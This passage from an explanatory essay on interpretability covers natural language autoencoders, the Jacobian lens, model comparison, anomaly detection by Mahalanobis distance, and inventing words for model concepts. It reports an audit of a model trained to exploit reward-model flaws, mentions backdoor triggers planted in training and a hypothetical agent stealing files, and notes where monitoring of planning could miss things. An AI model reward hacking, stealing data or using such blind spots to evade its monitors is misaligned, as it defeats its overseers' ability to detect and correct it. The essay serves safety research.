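But an NLA's explanations are often false when read literally. For a passage about Korean history, one NLA produced the false claim that the text mentioned a chronicle called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. When the researchers deleted individual claims, reconstruction worsened most without the true ones, less without false ones on the right topic, and least without unrelated ones. A false claim can apparently help the reconstructor by conveying the gist, even though it misleads a person who takes it literally. The researchers recommend reading for themes and trusting claims that recur over several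 neighbouring tokens.

Finding out whether people understand a description requires testing them. They could read the description and then predict which new passages will activate a feature, or what the model will do next.

NLAs have already helped researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

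In another test, AI agents audited a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Agents with an NLA could trace the model's behavior to this root cause without seeing any of the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, which exploits one of the supposed flaws, but the SAE's dictionary had no feature for the general idea of exploiting them. The NLA could express that idea by combining ordinary words.

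That idea was familiar to people, however, and the model had read documents about it. The method may do worse with information that a model uses but can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger planted in training, which a model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it. They don't know how common such information is. The method also takes a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so running one on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

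### How much activity is ready to become words

The Jacobian lens shows which parts of an activation are poised to come out as words, whether or not the model ever writes them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the model's final layer, for the same token and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

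$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model write at some point. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while concentrating on the value of $3^2 - 2$. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

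The lens assigns a direction to each token. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for all possible sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer.

Much of the other 90% belongs to concepts that have names, so it is not simply a store of concepts that nobody can express. The researchers extracted a vector for each of many named concepts from the model's activations when it was asked about them. Typically, only 6–7% of a vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length, lay in the J-space. This small part has the most influence on the model's answer when it reports what it is thinking of. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another item's vector, such as a different sport's, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest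 of the vector.

SAE features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping. When a passage called for an adjective, Claude supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only if the prompt asked about parts of speech. Claude was using a familiar grammatical distinction without being about to name it, so activity outside the J-space can involve concepts people already know.

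The lens can also miss a concept that is ready for use. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no word could appear as several loosely related ones. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readouts. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they fail to recognize.

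A search for unfamiliar concepts could start with features that strongly affect behaviour but have little presence in the J-space. Most of these features would probably be grammatical. Testing for nonlocality might help remove those that depend on only a word or two, but some grammatical features would remain because not all grammar is local.

When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5, it still predicted most ordinary text about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that require several silent steps of reasoning fell to near zero. This is mildly reassuring for safety, because if deliberate planning also depends on representations tied to words, people have a decent chance of reading the plans. The researchers don't think monitoring the J-space would be enough, though. A well-practised behaviour may not need it, and a plan could depend on a concept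 that has no single token. Pierucci and colleagues add that even a model that reported everything it could about an internal state might only list the inputs that activate it and the states similar to it, which would not amount to a translation.

### Comparing models and flagging unusual activity

Researchers can also look for differences first and describe them afterwards. Peng and colleagues describe studies that use SAEs to find features that distinguish the outputs of two versions of a model. One study found that the larger of two OLMo2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference that researchers would be unlikely to plan a test for. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. They found that reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the lens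 while the model was still reading the user's message, but only after this training.

In both cases researchers ended up describing what they found in words, but selecting the features that differ doesn't require words. A team could rank every feature by how much its activity changed when the office agent was trained by trial and error. If this training had created $q$, feature 48,213 might be near the top. Many harmless features would also rank high, and the ranking would miss a concept that both versions of the agent shared.

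Anomaly detection compares a model with its own past activity. The team records activations on tasks where they trust the agent's behaviour, and calculates the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers vary together. A standard measure of how unusual a new activation $a$ looks is

$$D^2(a) = (a - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Then $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ are equally far from the average, but $(3, 0)$ scores 9 and $(0, 3)$ scores 1, because the second number often reaches 3.

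This could help with the blind spot described earlier, in which testers build a new environment for each run and $q$ never holds. If the trusted tasks come from those environments, $q$ will be absent, so the first out-of-date check in real work may look strange even though nobody has the concept. But if the trusted tasks include cases where $q$ held and the agent did nothing wrong, $q$ will look normal.

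An alarm also doesn't show that the agent did harm, since most unusual activity is innocent. Suppose the agent steals files in one task out of 2,000, as in the earlier example, and the detector flags every theft plus 0.1% of ordinary tasks. In a million tasks, it will flag 500 thefts and about 1,000 tasks where nothing is wrong. Someone then has to separate the thefts from the false alarms, and without a description of what set off the detector, they can judge only by the outcomes.

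### The case for new words

A team that discusses feature 48,213 every day will want a better name for it. The describer's label, "official checks and approvals", is inaccurate. Hewitt and colleagues argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent words instead. A new word is short, and people can combine it with other words, as they did with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". As with *sentiment*$_M$, using it also helps them remember that the model's concept may differ from theirs.

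They add that words that survive tend to be at a useful level of abstraction. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that the listener learns very little from it.

The saving is easy to calculate with the earlier figures of 14 bits per word and 4,200 bits for a 300-word definition. If people learn the definition once and then use the new word $n$ times, the average cost per use is

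$$\frac{4{,}200 + 14n}{n} = 14 + \frac{4{,}200}{n}$$

Averaged over 100 uses, this comes to 56 bits per use, the same as the four-word label "official checks and approvals". So even when a concept takes a page to define, a new word for it takes no more bits than a rough label after 100 uses, and fewer after that, while being more accurate. For $q$ the saving comes much sooner. "Something that somebody checked, that has changed since, and that nobody will check again before relying on it" is 18 words, or 252 bits, so a new word for it takes fewer bits on average than the four-word label from the seventh use.

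Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views, one of which is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. They reply that systems that outperform people at a task are likely to widen the gap, since by definition we don't yet know how to do what those systems do. AlphaZero gives some support to their conclusion, though a system can outperform people without having new concepts.

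Another view is that our vocabulary is already sufficient, because a long enough explanation can convey anything. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, and argue only that the description may be too cumbersome to use or to combine with other ideas. That is a sensible reason to invent words, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in their title, and it doesn't address alien concepts. Natural language autoencoders have since helped explain some surprising behaviour in Claude without any new vocabulary.

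The remaining two views come from researchers who want more detail. Some hope to map all of a model's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this will scale, and point out that a complete map of the connections in a tiny worm's nervous system has not been enough to understand the worm. Step 4 of Pierucci and colleagues' programme could run into the same problem, because researchers might learn how thousands of unnamed features relate to one another and still not know what any of them is for. Others hold that an exact, mechanical account needs no abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues ask which level would count as exact, since a network can be described as layers, circuits or single units, and the computer it runs on can be described as atoms. Since nobody wants an explanation in terms of atoms, everyone accepts some abstraction.

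Having a word for a concept doesn't mean we understand it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. "Feature 48,213" was already a name, and replacing it with something easier to pronounce adds no information. It could even do harm if a team became so used to the word that they forgot they had never understood it. Researchers have trained Gemma to use new words, one of which stands for whatever Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma's average rating of its own answers was 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for the opposite. A person can therefore use the word successfully without being able to rate answers the way Gemma would.

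The calculation above also assumes that the lesson works. A definition that people can repeat but not apply is like "gloobish", which they could use only by watching the red light. To test whether a team has learned a concept, someone could show it examples, turn off the model, and ask it to sort new cases, including some from areas the examples didn't cover. A second group should study random examples for just as long and sort the same cases. The grandmasters' chess lessons lacked this comparison. If the team sorts the cases better than the second group, it has learned at least part of the concept.
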